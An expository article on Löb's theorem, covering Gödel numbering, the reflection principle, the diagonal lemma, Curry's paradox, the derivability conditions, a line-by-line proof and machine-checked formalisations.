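# Löb's theorem and the limits of a system's trust in its own proofs

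## What Löb's theorem says about a system that trusts its own proofs

Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, is a result in mathematical logic about formal systems that can express statements about their own proofs. It concerns sentences of the form "if this system proves P, then P is true", which anyone who relies on the system would accept for every P. Löb showed that the system can prove such a sentence only if it already proves P. A system that proved the sentence for every P would therefore prove everything, including that 0 equals 1.

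The theorem began as the answer to a puzzle and is now regarded, like Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems of 1931, as a basic fact about provability. It also bears on whether a reasoner that accepts only what it can prove can prove that its own proofs are reliable. This matters in practice when designing a machine that acts on proofs, because the machine may have to judge its own future reasoning or a successor that reasons in the same way.

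### Theories, and proofs written as numbers

A theory T is a fixed set of axioms and rules of inference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* also requires that an algorithm be able to decide whether a given sentence is an axiom and whether a given step applies a rule correctly. A machine can therefore check any alleged proof line by line, even if it cannot find one. "T proves P" means that a finite proof of P from T's axioms exists, whether or not anyone has written it down.

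The standard example is Peano arithmetic, or PA. Its language has the usual logical symbols, plus symbols for zero, adding one, addition and multiplication. A few axioms specify how these operations behave. The rest are instances of induction: if 0 has some property, and n + 1 has it whenever n has it, then every number has it. PA has one such axiom for each property that a formula of its language can define, so there are infinitely many, but it is routine to check whether a given sentence is one of them.

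This vocabulary has no terms for sentences or proofs, so Gödel gave each sentence and each proof a number. Suppose that 11 stands for "0" and 12 for "=". Then the sentence "0 = 0" has the code 111211. A proof is a list of sentences, so its code can be the codes of its lines in order, separated by a reserved pair of digits. The philosopher Graham Priest points out in an essay for Inference (2021) that the idea is less strange now than in 1931, since every computer stores its programs as binary numbers.

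Once proofs are numbers, checking a proof is a calculation. The checker splits a long number into parts, compares the parts, and looks for the patterns that the rules allow. PA can express every calculation of this kind. The online textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* sets out the result in detail. There is a formula Proof(y, x), built from nothing but arithmetic, that behaves as follows for any particular numbers n and m:

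- if n codes a proof in T of the sentence with code m, then T proves Proof(n, m);
- if n does not code such a proof, then T proves the negation of Proof(n, m).

"Some number y codes a proof of the sentence with code m" is also a sentence of arithmetic. When m is the code of P, logicians abbreviate this sentence as □P, read as "P is provable in T". The textbook warns that □P contains only a numeral for P's code, not P itself, although the notation suggests otherwise.

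□P means that some number codes a proof of P. Checking whether a particular number does so always ends with an answer, but searching for such a number may never end, because there are infinitely many to try. If P has no proof, T can prove for each number separately that it does not code one, and still have no proof that this holds for all numbers.

### P, □P and "T proves P"

Three claims here are easy to confuse. We can use Goldbach's conjecture (G) as an example. It states that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, and mathematicians have neither proved nor refuted it.

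G is a sentence about even numbers and primes. □G is also a sentence of arithmetic, but it states that some number has the complicated arithmetical property of coding a proof of G. "T proves G" is an English statement about T, made from outside T, and not a sentence of arithmetic.

□G is true of the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on exactly when T proves G. If T proves G, the proof has a code, so □G is true. If □G is true, one of those numbers codes a proof of G, so T proves G. This does not guarantee that T proves G whenever it proves □G, because a theory can prove false sentences.

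A theory T is consistent if there is no sentence A for which it proves both A and not-A. This matters because, in ordinary logic, a theory that proves one contradiction proves every sentence. A implies "A or B" for any B, and "A or B" together with not-A implies B. So a theory is consistent exactly when there is at least one sentence it does not prove. T is sound if every sentence it proves is true of the ordinary natural numbers. A sound theory is consistent, because two sentences that contradict each other cannot both be true.

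However, a consistent theory need not be sound, as an exercise in the textbook shows. If PA is consistent, then adding the axiom "PA proves 0 = 1" gives a theory that is still consistent, although the new axiom is false. A contradiction in the enlarged theory would give a PA proof that PA is consistent, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. The enlarged theory therefore proves □(0 = 1), where □ now means provability in that theory, but does not prove 0 = 1.

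### The reflection principle

The reflection principle for P is the sentence □P → P (if P is provable, then P). The full reflection schema consists of this sentence for every P.

Both look harmless to someone who trusts T. The arrow rules out only the case where the left side is true and the right side is false. If T is sound, every instance of the schema is true. When T proves P, P is true, so the conditional holds. When T does not prove P, □P is false, so the conditional also holds. Priest goes further in Inference, suggesting that the instances seem true by the meaning of "prove", since to prove something is to establish it.

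The principle □P → P also seems to claim little. It rules out a proof of P when P is false, but it does not assert P or that a proof of P exists. One might well expect a theory that can describe its own proofs to rule out such a proof too.

For some sentences it does so at no cost. If T already proves P, then T also proves □P → P, by the elementary rule that a conditional follows from its right side. Löb's theorem is the converse:

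> If T proves □P → P, then T proves P.

Löb's theorem holds for PA and for every theory that contains enough arithmetic and whose provability formula meets three modest conditions. Together with the elementary rule, it implies that T proves the schema's instance for a sentence P exactly when T proves P. Other instances may be true even though T does not prove them.

### Trust about one sentence and trust about all

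The consequences of Löb's theorem for a theory T depend on how much T proves about its own reliability. If T proves the reflection principle for a single sentence P, then T also proves P. Whether that is disastrous depends on P.

Goldbach's conjecture, G, shows how odd even the mild case is. Write □ for provability in PA. If PA is consistent, then □G → G is true, and we can see this without knowing whether G is true. Suppose PA proved G and G were false. Then some even number greater than 2 would not be a sum of two primes. A finite calculation would show this, and PA could reproduce the calculation and so refute G, which would make PA inconsistent. This short argument would satisfy most mathematicians, but by Löb's theorem PA cannot prove □G → G unless it also proves G. Any PA proof of □G → G could be turned into a PA proof of Goldbach's conjecture.

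When P is "0 = 1", □P → P amounts to the claim that PA is consistent, because PA proves that 0 is not 1. Few people doubt this claim, but if PA proved it, Löb's theorem would yield a PA proof of 0 = 1, and PA would be inconsistent.

By Löb's theorem, a theory that proved □P → P for every sentence P would also prove every P, including both Goldbach's conjecture and its negation, and would therefore be inconsistent. So a consistent theory of the kind the theorem covers can prove some instances of its own reflection schema, but never all of them.

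In a short paper of 1933, which Halbach and Visser discuss in *The Henkin Sentence* (2014), Gödel had already remarked that no fixed system containing arithmetic can prove the whole schema for its own provability, because it would then prove its own consistency. His argument uses only the instance where P is an obviously false equation, so it leaves open what happens when P might be true, as with Goldbach's conjecture. Löb's theorem covers those cases too.

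### Theorems as beliefs

Describing a system T as trusting its own proofs treats its theorems as its beliefs. T believes P when it proves P, and it trusts itself about P when it proves □P → P. Löb's theorem then sounds like a remark about psychology, namely that a system that believes "if I believe P, then P is true" already believes P.

Treating a system's beliefs as the theorems of a formal theory is a modelling choice that the mathematics doesn't require. Its main advantage is precision. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on provability logic (2008), provability in a fixed theory of arithmetic has a single, unproblematic meaning, unlike knowledge or necessity. But the model also makes beliefs unlike those of people, and a machine's beliefs need not fit it either. Theorems include every logical consequence of the axioms, even those whose shortest proofs are too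 long to write out. They have no degrees of confidence, and later evidence never removes them. Löb's theorem applies to a reasoner only to the extent that its beliefs behave like the theorems of a mechanically checkable theory, so anyone who finds the theorem's conclusion unacceptable may reasonably start by questioning the model.

### Henkin's question

Löb was working on a problem that the American logician Leon Henkin had posed in the June 1952 issue of the *Journal of Symbolic Logic*, not looking for a result about self-trust. Gödel had constructed a sentence that in effect asserts its own unprovability, and had shown that no consistent theory of the relevant kind proves it. Henkin considered its counterpart, a sentence that uses its own code number to express its own provability. He asked whether this sentence is provable or independent, meaning neither provable nor refutable.

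Gödel's reasoning does not settle whether this sentence is provable. The sentence is true if it is provable and false if it is not, and neither supposition leads to a contradiction. Henkin did not list refutability as an option. Halbach and Visser suggest that this is probably because a theory that refuted the sentence would prove that something is unprovable in it, which amounts to proving its own consistency.

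Georg Kreisel replied in 1953 that the answer depends on which formula one uses to express provability. His test for such a formula was whether T proves it of exactly those numbers that are codes of sentences T proves. He produced two formulas that pass this test and give opposite answers. Henkin supplied simpler examples, which Kreisel mentioned in footnotes. Let q be the code of the sentence "q = q, or the sentence with code q is provable". T proves this sentence at once, because q = q. Now let q instead be the code of "q ≠ q, and the sentence with code q is provable". T refutes this sentence at once, because its first clause is false. In each case the extra clause changes the ordinary provability formula only at the number q, and the new formula still passes Kreisel's test because the first sentence is provable and the second is not.

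In a 1954 review of Kreisel's paper, Henkin objected that "provable or equal to q" is a different proposition from "provable", even if the two hold of the same sentences. The direct way to express provability is to state that a proof exists, and Kreisel's methods did not show what happens when it is expressed that way. The objection seems right, because the answer in both examples comes from the added clause and does not depend on what counts as a proof.

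Löb (1955) answered the question in this stricter form. In a four-page paper, *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin*, he listed conditions that the ordinary provability formula satisfies and derived from them that Henkin's sentence is provable. If T proves that H is equivalent to □H, then T proves □H → H, and so, by Löb's theorem, T proves H. The same holds for every sentence that T proves equivalent to its own provability, however one constructs it.

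An earlier version of Löb's paper applied his method only to Henkin's problem, and the referee suggested the general theorem, according to a footnote in the published paper. Löb does not name the referee there. Visser later asked Kreisel, who said it must of course have been Henkin. Halbach and Visser report that Henkin confirmed this when Visser asked him.

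## Building a sentence that speaks of its own provability

Löb's proof starts from a sentence L that T proves equivalent to "if L is provable, then P":

> T proves L ↔ (□L → P).

We can call L a Löb sentence for P, where P can be any sentence, true or false. In English we could write L as "if this sentence is provable, then P", but arithmetic has no expression for "this sentence". It does have numerals, which are expressions that name particular numbers, so an obvious plan is to put the numeral for L's code inside L.

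With the usual ways of coding, a sentence cannot contain the numeral for its own code, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* notes. PA's numeral for n is a zero with n signs for "plus one" in front of it. If each symbol takes two digits of the code, any sentence containing that numeral has a code more than 2n digits long, so the code is far larger than n. But a sentence can describe a calculation whose result is the sentence's own code, and the numbers in that description can be much smaller than the code.

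### Löb's construction

Löb used a method he credited to Gödel. It relies on a function B(k, l) that mimics substitution. If k is the code of an expression, B(k, l) is the code of the expression that results from replacing the variable a everywhere in it with the numeral for l.

Suppose "a is even" has code 31. Then B(31, 6) is the code of "6 is even", and B(31, 31) is the code of "31 is even". So we can substitute a formula's own code into it. In this case the result is a false sentence about the number 31. It isn't about itself, because its own code is a different number.

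Things change when the formula itself mentions B(a, a). The codes here are made up and much too small to be realistic:

1. Take the formula "if the sentence with code B(a, a) is provable, then P". Suppose its code is 57.
2. Replace a with 57. The result is the sentence "if the sentence with code B(57, 57) is provable, then P". Call it L.
3. Calculate B(57, 57). The rule is to take the expression with code 57, replace a with 57, and find the code of the result. Step 2 has just made that replacement, and the result was L. So B(57, 57) is the code of L. Suppose it is 903.

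L therefore states that if the sentence with code 903 is provable, then P. The sentence with code 903 is L itself. L does not contain the numeral for 903; its only numeral is the one for 57, which occurs twice.

L and □L → P are different sentences, because L contains "B(57, 57)" where □L contains the numeral for 903. But T proves by calculation that B(57, 57) = 903, so it proves the two sentences equivalent.

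PA also has no symbol for B, so we need a formula S(x, y, z), built from addition and multiplication, that holds exactly when z = B(x, y). L then becomes "there is a z such that S(57, 57, z), and if the sentence with code z is provable, then P". To get the equivalence, T must prove that 903 is the only number z for which S(57, 57, z) holds. PA proves this, again by calculation.

### A program that prints its own source

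Programmers know the same trick from programs that print their own text. Gross, Gallagher and Fallenstein (2016), in *Löb’s Theorem*, give this example in the language Python:

```
T = 'T = %s\nprint(T %% repr(T))'
print(T % repr(T))
```

The first line stores a template, which is the text of the whole program with a hole, marked %s, where the template itself should appear. The second line puts a quoted copy of the template in the hole and prints the result, which is exactly the two lines above.

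A program cannot contain a complete quoted copy of itself, because the copy would be longer than the program. The template avoids this problem by having a hole where its own quoted copy will go. The template corresponds to the formula with code 57, the hole to the variable a, and the quoted copy to the numeral for 57. Filling the hole corresponds to calculating B(57, 57).

Gross and colleagues then suppose that Python has a function that takes the text of a claim and returns the claim that a proof of it exists. If this function replaces the print command, the program produces Henkin's sentence, which asserts its own provability. Adding "implies P" produces L instead.

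### The diagonal lemma

Nothing in the construction depended on the particular formula "if the sentence with code x is provable, then P". Any other formula with one variable would have done, and the general result is the diagonal lemma:

> For every formula A(x) with x as its only free variable, there is a sentence D such that T proves D ↔ A(d), where d is the numeral for D's code.

To prove it, we take the formula "the sentence with code B(a, a) has property A" and substitute the formula's own code for a. L is the sentence we get when A(x) is "if the sentence with code x is provable, then P".

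The lemma needs very little arithmetic. *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* (2025) proves it for theories that extend PA, but notes that this assumption is only for convenience. *On the Truth of Gödelian and Rosserian Sentences* (2020) proves it for Robinson arithmetic, which has the basic facts about addition and multiplication but no induction. Induction is unnecessary because T only has to prove the result of one calculation on particular numbers, not that substitution behaves well in general. Some languages, however, are too limited to form L. Löb's theorem also needs more than the lemma, because its proof uses facts about □.

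The proof is short, but many logicians find it opaque. The *Handbook of Proof Theory* calls it "quite simple but rather tricky and difficult to conceptualize". *The diagonal lemma as the formalized Grelling paradox* quotes this remark and tries to make the proof clearer by comparing it to Grelling's paradox, which concerns words that do or do not describe themselves. For example, "short" describes itself because it is a short word, while "long" does not. The paradox arises when we ask whether "does not describe itself" describes itself. On this reading, the lemma translates the paradox into arithmetic. Substituting a formula's own code into it corresponds to applying a word to itself, and B(a, a) is the code of the result. The last step of the construction applies a formula about self-application to itself, just as the paradox applies "does not describe itself" to itself.

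### Gödel's and Henkin's sentences

The same lemma gives Gödel's sentence when applied to the formula "the sentence with code x is not provable", and Henkin's when applied to "the sentence with code x is provable".

| Sentence | In words | What T proves | Equivalent without self-reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel's, G | this sentence is not provable | G ↔ not-□G | T is consistent |
| Henkin's, H | this sentence is provable | H ↔ □H | 0 = 0 |
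| Löb's, L | if this sentence is provable, then P | L ↔ (□L → P) | □P → P |

The last column assumes that □ is the ordinary provability formula. Halbach and Visser give the first two entries. They also report a theorem that Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin proved independently in the 1970s. For every sentence that refers to itself only inside □, the theorem gives an equivalent sentence with no self-reference. For L, that sentence is the reflection principle for P. When P is "0 = 1", L amounts to "this sentence is not provable", so Gödel's sentence is a special case of Löb's.

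A sentence can have the required equivalence without being about itself. In Henkin's case, 0 = 0 is an example, because T proves both 0 = 0 and □(0 = 0), and so proves them equivalent. Löb's proof uses only the equivalence between L and □L → P, so it doesn't matter whether L refers to itself, or what that would mean.

### Curry's paradox

If we replace "provable" with "true" in L, we get the sentence C, "if C is true, then P". It leads to a paradox named after the logician Haskell Curry, who published a version about properties in 1942. The paradox relies on the truth schema, by which "A is true" is equivalent to A for every sentence A. The schema seems obvious. For example, "snow is white" is true exactly when snow is white.

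The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Curry’s Paradox* (2017) sets out the argument in six steps:

1. Suppose that C is true.
2. By the truth schema, we then have C itself, which is "if C is true, then P".
3. From steps 1 and 2, we get P.
4. Steps 1 to 3 derived P from the supposition that C is true. So, without the supposition, if C is true, then P.
5. Step 4 is C. By the truth schema, C is true.
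6. From steps 4 and 5, we get P.

P could be any sentence, because no step of the argument depends on its content. If P is "all numbers are prime", the argument proves that all numbers are prime. Gross and colleagues use the argument to prove that Santa Claus exists and then, with a second sentence, that he does not.

In arithmetic, the paradox becomes a proof that no consistent theory to which the diagonal lemma applies has a formula True(x) for which it proves the truth schema. If T had such a formula, the lemma would supply C, T could carry out the six steps for every P, and T would prove everything. This result is a form of Alfred Tarski's theorem that no formula of arithmetic defines arithmetical truth. The answer is less clear for English, because English does have the word "true". Some philosophers restrict the truth schema, while others change the logic.

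The version about truth dates from 1955, when the philosopher Peter Geach and Löb each published it. Löb added it after his theorem, at his referee's suggestion. He presented it as a by-product of his method and did not mention Curry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Curry's Paradox* quotes van Benthem (1978) on the "strange anti-parallel" with Gödel. Gödel had turned a known paradox about truth into a theorem about provability, whereas Löb's theorem came first and the paradox came out of its proof.

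### A paradox without "not"

Löb also remarked that the paradox does not use the word "not", unlike the liar paradox, whose sentence is "this sentence is not true". He thought the paradox could therefore be used to test formal systems that have no symbol for negation. Such a system cannot express not-A, so it cannot prove both A and not-A, but it is still useless if it proves every sentence.

The remark also matters for attempts to solve the liar paradox by changing the rules for "not". Some logics allow a sentence to be equivalent to its own negation without everything following from it. Geach pointed out that a "queer sort of negation" does not help with Curry's sentence, and that anyone who wants to keep the unrestricted truth schema must change the rules for "if". Some logicians have tried to restrict step 3, which uses the supposition twice, once directly and once through step 2. Logicians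 have also tried to restrict step 4, which turns a derivation from a supposition into an "if" sentence.

### From "true" to "provable"

We now change "true" back to "provable in T", so that L replaces C, and try to carry out the argument in T. The original argument used the truth schema at steps 2 and 5, in opposite directions.

Step 5 went from C to "C is true", and a similar step works for provability. If T proves L, then T also proves □L, because T can check the proof of L.

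Step 2 went from "C is true" to C. The corresponding step for provability, from □L to L, requires □L → L, the reflection principle for L. We have no reason to think that T proves this principle, so the six steps show only that if T proves it, then T proves P.

This is already a theorem with a condition, but the condition concerns L, which is of no interest in itself. Löb replaced that condition with one on P. From □L, his proof derives □P where Curry's argument derived P, and the assumption □P → P then gives P. If T does not prove □P → P, the argument stops at □P. There is no paradox, because T can have a sentence L for every P and still prove □P → P for only some P.

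Whether "provable" is a safer word than "true" depends on what "provable" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a theory of provability in the informal, everyday sense, with two rules. The first allows us to infer A from "A is provable". The second allows us to infer "A is provable" once the theory has proved A. Both seem right, but together they bring back Curry's paradox, with "provable" in place of "true". Formal provability avoids the paradox only because T does not have the first rule for every sentence. This lack of full reflection also makes □ seem a poor match for the everyday idea of proof.

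### Reading the theorem as a fact about programs

We can also see the difference between truth and provability by running programs. Gross and colleagues use a standard correspondence between logic and programming, in which a statement corresponds to a type of data and a proof of the statement corresponds to a program that produces something of that type. A proof of "if A, then B" is a program that turns anything of type A into something of type B.

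On this reading, □P is the type of program texts that produce a P when run. A proof of □P → P is an interpreter, a program that takes such a text and runs it.

A program that builds L only has to handle its own text as data, as the self-printing program does. To build C, it has to evaluate that text, because C makes a claim about what is true rather than about which texts exist. The text describes the sentence the program is trying to build, so evaluating it starts the same task again. Gross and colleagues also write out this version, which runs forever without producing a sentence.

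If Löb's theorem holds for a language in which every program halts, that language cannot have an interpreter for its own programs at every type. One of its types is empty and corresponds to a false statement such as 0 = 1. By Löb's theorem, an interpreter for that type would yield a program that produces a member of it, which is impossible.

Brown and Palsberg's (2016) self-interpreter for Fω, a language in which every program halts, appears to be a counterexample. Gross and colleagues explain that it represents the language's programs as data but does not represent their types separately, so this form of the theorem does not apply to it.

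## From the reflection principle to a proof of P, line by line

Besides the sentence L, Löb's proof needs three facts about the formula □. Logicians call them the derivability conditions. They hold for all sentences A and B:

- D1: if T proves A, then T proves □A.
- D2: T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- D3: T proves □A → □□A.

Each condition describes something T can prove about its own proofs. By D1, whenever T proves a sentence, it also proves that the sentence is provable. By D2, T proves that if it can prove both A → B and A, it can prove B. By D3, T proves that D1 holds for T. None of the conditions lets T infer A from □A, which would require the reflection principle.

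D1 is easy to confuse with the sentence A → □A, but D1 applies only to sentences that T proves, while A → □A means that A is provable if it is true. *Löb's Theorem and Provability Predicates in Coq* (Bailitis, 2024) reports a warning from a textbook by Halbach and Leigh that a theory that proved A → □A for every A would prove □(0 = 1), its own inconsistency. The reason involves Gödel's sentence G, which T proves is equivalent to not-□G. If T also proved G → □G, it would refute G. It would then prove □G, because not-G is equivalent to □G, and by D1 it would also prove □(not-G). So T would prove that it proves a contradiction.

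### Why PA satisfies the conditions

D1 holds because, if n codes a proof of A, PA can prove by calculation that it does. PA therefore proves that some number codes a proof of A, which is the sentence □A.

D2 rests on the fact that we can turn a proof of A → B and a proof of A into a proof of B by writing one after the other and adding B as the last line. PA has to prove that this works for any two proofs, and proving each case separately is not enough. In Bailitis's example, a theory may prove for each particular n that a formula describing adding one relates n to n + 1, and still not prove that the formula relates every x to x + 1. So PA needs general facts about lists, such as that the length of two joined lists is the sum of their lengths. Bailitis prints more than twenty lemmas of this kind for D2 alone, and some of them require induction.

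D3 is the hardest to prove. The argument for D1 turns a proof of A into a proof of □A, and for D3 PA itself has to prove that this always works. The usual method is to prove a more general result about Σ1 sentences, which state that some number passes a mechanical test. □A is a Σ1 sentence because it states that some number codes a proof of A. If a Σ1 sentence is true, we can find such a number by searching, and PA can verify that it passes. This argument can be formalized in PA, so PA proves A → □A for every Σ1 sentence A, though not for every sentence. Taking A to be □B gives □B → □□B, which is D3.

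Mechanical tests break down into sums, products and logical combinations of them, so we can start with sums. From outside PA, we can see that it proves 2 + 3 = 5 and every other correct sum of two particular numbers. PA itself has to prove that, for all x and y, there is a proof in PA of the sentence that states their sum. It does this by induction on y. There is a proof when y is 0, because adding 0 changes nothing, and a few more lines turn a proof for y into a proof for y + 1.

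The difficult part is "the sentence that states their sum". Inside PA, x and y are variables, but the sentence has to contain the numerals for whatever numbers they stand for. PA therefore needs a function that takes a number and returns the code of its numeral, and PA must prove how this function interacts with substitution. Considering only sentences without free variables doesn't avoid the problem, because their parts do have free variables. Bailitis reports that Świerczkowski, who worked out the details in 2003, found a formula with a free variable for which A → □A fails. *Finite Kripke models and provability interpretations in quantified modal logic* (2026) notes that D1 and D2 are enough to imply the general fact about Σ1 sentences once they allow variables of this kind, and that D3 then follows for the ordinary □.

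Löb proves D3 as the last of his five conditions. David Hilbert and Paul Bernays had shown in 1939 that their system of arithmetic satisfies the other four, which include D1 and D2. Another of the four, his condition III, concerns calculations: T proves that if a number x passes a test, then it is provable that x passes. Löb's argument from there is short:

1. T proves that if a particular number provably passes the test, then it is provable that some number passes. This needs only the logical rule that leads from "x passes" to "some number passes".
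2. By condition III, T proves that if some number passes the test, then that number provably passes.
3. So T proves that if some number passes the test, it is provable that some number does.

If the test is "codes a proof of A", the last line is □A → □□A. The argument takes less than a page only because most of the work is in proving condition III. Bailitis describes Hilbert and Bernays's proof of that condition as long and extremely technical.

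The three conditions do not guarantee that □ means provability. A formula that holds of every number, such as x = x, satisfies all of them. □P is then a theorem for every P, so Löb's theorem is true but trivial, since P follows from □P → P in one more step.

### The thirteen lines

Löb first shows, by reasoning outside T, that if T proves L, then T proves P. Suppose T proves L. By D1, T also proves □L. Since L is equivalent in T to □L → P, T proves □L → P, and therefore P.

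He then carries out the same argument inside T, which gives the theorem □L → □P. Inside T, D3 replaces D1, and D2 replaces the ordinary step of inferring B from A and A → B. This is why the proof needs all three conditions.

T proves every numbered line of the full derivation below. The first eight lines use only L and the derivability conditions, and they hold for any sentence P.

1. L ↔ (□L → P). The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence L with this property.
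2. L → (□L → P). This is one direction of line 1.
3. □(L → (□L → P)). T has proved line 2, so by D1 it proves that line 2 is provable.
4. □L → □(□L → P). By D2 and line 3, if L is provable, then so is "if L is provable, then P".
5. □(□L → P) → (□□L → □P). This is D2 again, with □L for A and P for B.
6. □L → (□□L → □P). This joins lines 4 and 5.
7. □L → □□L. This is D3, with L for A.
8. □L → □P. Line 6 asks for both □L and □□L, and by line 7 the former gives the latter. So if L is provable, P is provable.

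The remaining lines add the assumption of Löb's theorem.

9. □P → P. We assume that T proves the reflection principle for P.
10. □L → P. By line 8, □L gives □P, and by line 9, □P gives P.
11. L. Line 10 is the right side of the equivalence in line 1, so T proves the left side too.
12. □L. T has proved L, so by D1 it proves that L is provable.
13. P. This follows from lines 10 and 12.

Bailitis takes essentially this derivation from a textbook by Peter Smith and notes that Löb's original differs only slightly in the order of its steps. The table shows where each ingredient is used, and the rest is ordinary logic.

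| Ingredient | Lines | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed point, from L to □L → P | 1, 2 | lets T draw a consequence from L |
| Fixed point, from □L → P to L | 1, 11 | turns line 10 into a proof of L |
| D1 | 3, 12 | turns a theorem into a theorem about provability |
| D2 | 4, 5 | combines proofs inside □ |
| D3 | 7 | supplies □□L from □L |
| Hypothesis □P → P | 9, 10 | leads from □P to P |
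| Double use of □L | 8 | one supposition serves both line 4 and line 7 |

To reach line 8, we suppose □L once and use it twice, with line 4 to get □(□L → P) and with line 7 to get □□L. In a logic where the number of times we use a supposition matters, we could conclude from lines 6 and 7 only that two copies of □L together imply □P. We also use line 10 twice in the second half, to get L and then to get P, but line 10 is a theorem of T, not a supposition.

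Line 8 explains an equivalence from the table of self-referential sentences in the previous section, where L corresponded to the reflection principle for P. P implies □L → P, and so it implies L. By D1 and D2, □P therefore implies □L. Together with line 8, this means that T proves □L and □P equivalent. If we replace □L with □P in line 1, we get

> L ↔ (□P → P).

So once T proves the reflection principle for P, it also proves L, and the rest of the proof uses the fact that L is provable.

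The online post *Open technical problem* calls L a "weird self-referential sentence" and asks for a proof of Löb's theorem that doesn't use it. Instead, the proof itself would be self-referential, much like a program that prints its own source code.

### The derivation as a procedure

Each step of the derivation is mechanical, so we can read it as a procedure that takes a proof of □P → P and returns a proof of P:

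1. Construct L from P, and write out lines 1 to 8 with their proofs. This part does not depend on the input.
2. Copy the input, which proves line 9, and derive lines 10 and 11. The result is a complete proof of L.
3. Calculate the code of that proof. Then write out, in T, the calculation which shows that this number codes a proof of L. This proves line 12.
4. Combine lines 10 and 12 to get P.

The procedure never searches for a proof, so we know it will finish. It uses the input both as part of the proof of L and as part of a number that T then checks.

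Suppose that T is PA and P is "2 + 2 = 5". L then amounts to "if L is provable, then 2 + 2 = 5". PA proves the first eight lines. Line 8 is the claim that if L is provable, so is "2 + 2 = 5". This is true if PA is consistent, because PA then proves neither L nor "2 + 2 = 5".

Line 9 requires a PA proof of "if 2 + 2 = 5 is provable, then 2 + 2 = 5". The procedure would turn such a proof into a PA proof that 2 + 2 = 5. So if PA is consistent, it cannot prove that implication, just as it cannot prove the reflection principle for 0 = 1.

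If the input looks like a proof but contains an error, the procedure copies the error into its supposed proof of L, and the calculation for line 12 then shows that the number does not code a proof. The same happens if the input uses an axiom that PA lacks, such as "PA is consistent". With that axiom we can prove □P → P for this P, and even L, but □L requires a proof of L in PA, which we do not have.

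The procedure is useful for some sentences, such as Henkin's sentence H. Given the proof of □H → H that comes with H, it produces a proof of H.

Line 8 also corresponds to a function that takes the code of any proof of L and returns the code of a proof of P. *Auto formalisation of Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem in Binary Recursive Arithmetic* (Coquand, 2026) constructs such a function for the case where P is "0 = 1" and L is Gödel's sentence. The theory itself proves that this function turns any proof of Gödel's sentence into a proof of 0 = 1.

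#### How long the output is

Löb gives no estimate of the output's length, but we can see from the steps that the output is always longer than the input, and that a longer input gives a longer output. The proof of L at line 11 consists of the input, a part that depends only on P, and a few connecting lines. The output contains that whole proof and a written-out check of it.

The size of the check depends on the notation for the number in T. Suppose the proof of L had only 1,000 symbols, which is unrealistically small, and each symbol took two digits of the code. The code would have 2,000 digits, and PA's standard numeral for it would need at least 10¹⁹⁹⁹ signs for "plus one", so the output would be exponentially longer than the input.

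However, □L means only that some number codes a proof of L, and PA has a shorter term for that number. We can build it by repeated doubling, as in binary notation, using a few symbols for each of its roughly 6,600 binary digits. With a suitable coding, the number of steps in the check is at most a fixed power of the length of the proof of L, and each step takes a modest amount of arithmetic to write out, so the output's length is also at most a fixed power of that length. The extra length doesn't matter when proofs may have any length, but it does matter for a reasoner that accepts only proofs below some limit.

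### The theorem inside the theory

Löb's theorem is a claim about T from outside, but T can also prove a version of it:

> T proves □(□P → P) → □P.

This is the internal form. It states that if the reflection principle for P is provable, then P is provable. Bailitis traces it to the philosopher Timothy Smiley, who credited discussions with Saul Kripke and remarked only that it follows if we formalise Löb's proof. We can derive it from lines 1 and 8, without assuming line 9. T proves each of the following:

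- (a) (□P → P) → (□L → P). Suppose □P → P. By line 8, □L gives □P, which then gives P.
- (b) (□P → P) → L. By line 1, we can replace □L → P with L.
- (c) □(□P → P) → □L. This comes from (b) by D1 and D2.
- (d) □(□P → P) → □P. This joins (c) and line 8.

The original theorem follows from the internal form. If T proves □P → P, then by D1 it proves □(□P → P), and by the internal form it proves □P. From □P and □P → P, T proves P.

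The internal form holds even when T does not prove □P → P. The original theorem does not apply to such a P, but a proof in T can still use the internal form under a supposition or inside another □. For example, when P is "0 = 1", the internal form states that if T proves its own consistency, then T is inconsistent. So T proves Gödel's second incompleteness theorem about itself, but if T is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency.

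A theory much weaker than PA can prove the internal form about PA. Saitou and Noguchi (2026), in *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, derive it in IΣ1, a theory with induction only for properties of the form "some number passes a mechanical test". This fits the argument for D3, which applied induction to the property that a proof of a certain sum exists.

The internal form can also replace D3. Let B be the sentence "A and □A". If A holds, then so does □B → B, because □B implies □A. By D1 and D2, □A therefore implies □(□B → B). By the internal form, this implies □B, which implies □□A. So □A implies □□A, which is D3. D1, D2 and the internal form are also the basis of a modal logic called GL, which treats □ as a logical symbol. Robert Solovay showed that GL proves exactly the general laws of provability that PA can prove.

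The argument so far covers one sentence P at a time. Bailitis reports that Halbach and Leigh prove a single sentence that covers every P at once, with a variable for P's code. Their proof requires versions of D2 and D3 that also cover all sentences at once, and a modified diagonal lemma.

### Machine-checked proofs

A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof in a formal language. The thirteen lines are easy to check with one. Showing that an actual provability formula satisfies D1, D2 and D3 takes more work.

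Lawrence Paulson was the first to do this, as part of his 2015 proof of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem in the proof assistant Isabelle. He used a theory of finite sets that is as strong as PA but makes sentences and proofs easier to code. Bailitis added Löb's theorem to Paulson's work in just over 100 lines. An earlier machine-checked proof of Löb's theorem, by Gross, Gallagher and Fallenstein, concerns the types of a programming language rather than arithmetic.

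Bailitis also attempted a full proof in another proof assistant, Coq, since renamed Rocq. He proved Löb's theorem and its internal form for any formula that satisfies the three conditions, then tried to construct one. To make this easier, he extended PA with symbols for list operations. He proved D2 first and used it to prove D1, but he did not prove D3. The obstacle was the function that returns the code of a number's numeral, which he expected to be even harder to handle in arithmetic than in Paulson's set theory. *Löb's Theorem and Provability Predicates in Rocq*, a later summary by Bailitis, Kirst and Forster, still lists D3 as future work.

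Published accounts of D3 were of limited help. According to Bailitis, Paulson called a crucial aspect of the treatment in George Boolos's standard textbook "quite wrong" and took this as a sign of how complicated the material is. These comments suggest that few people had worked through every detail of D3, though the result itself was not in doubt.

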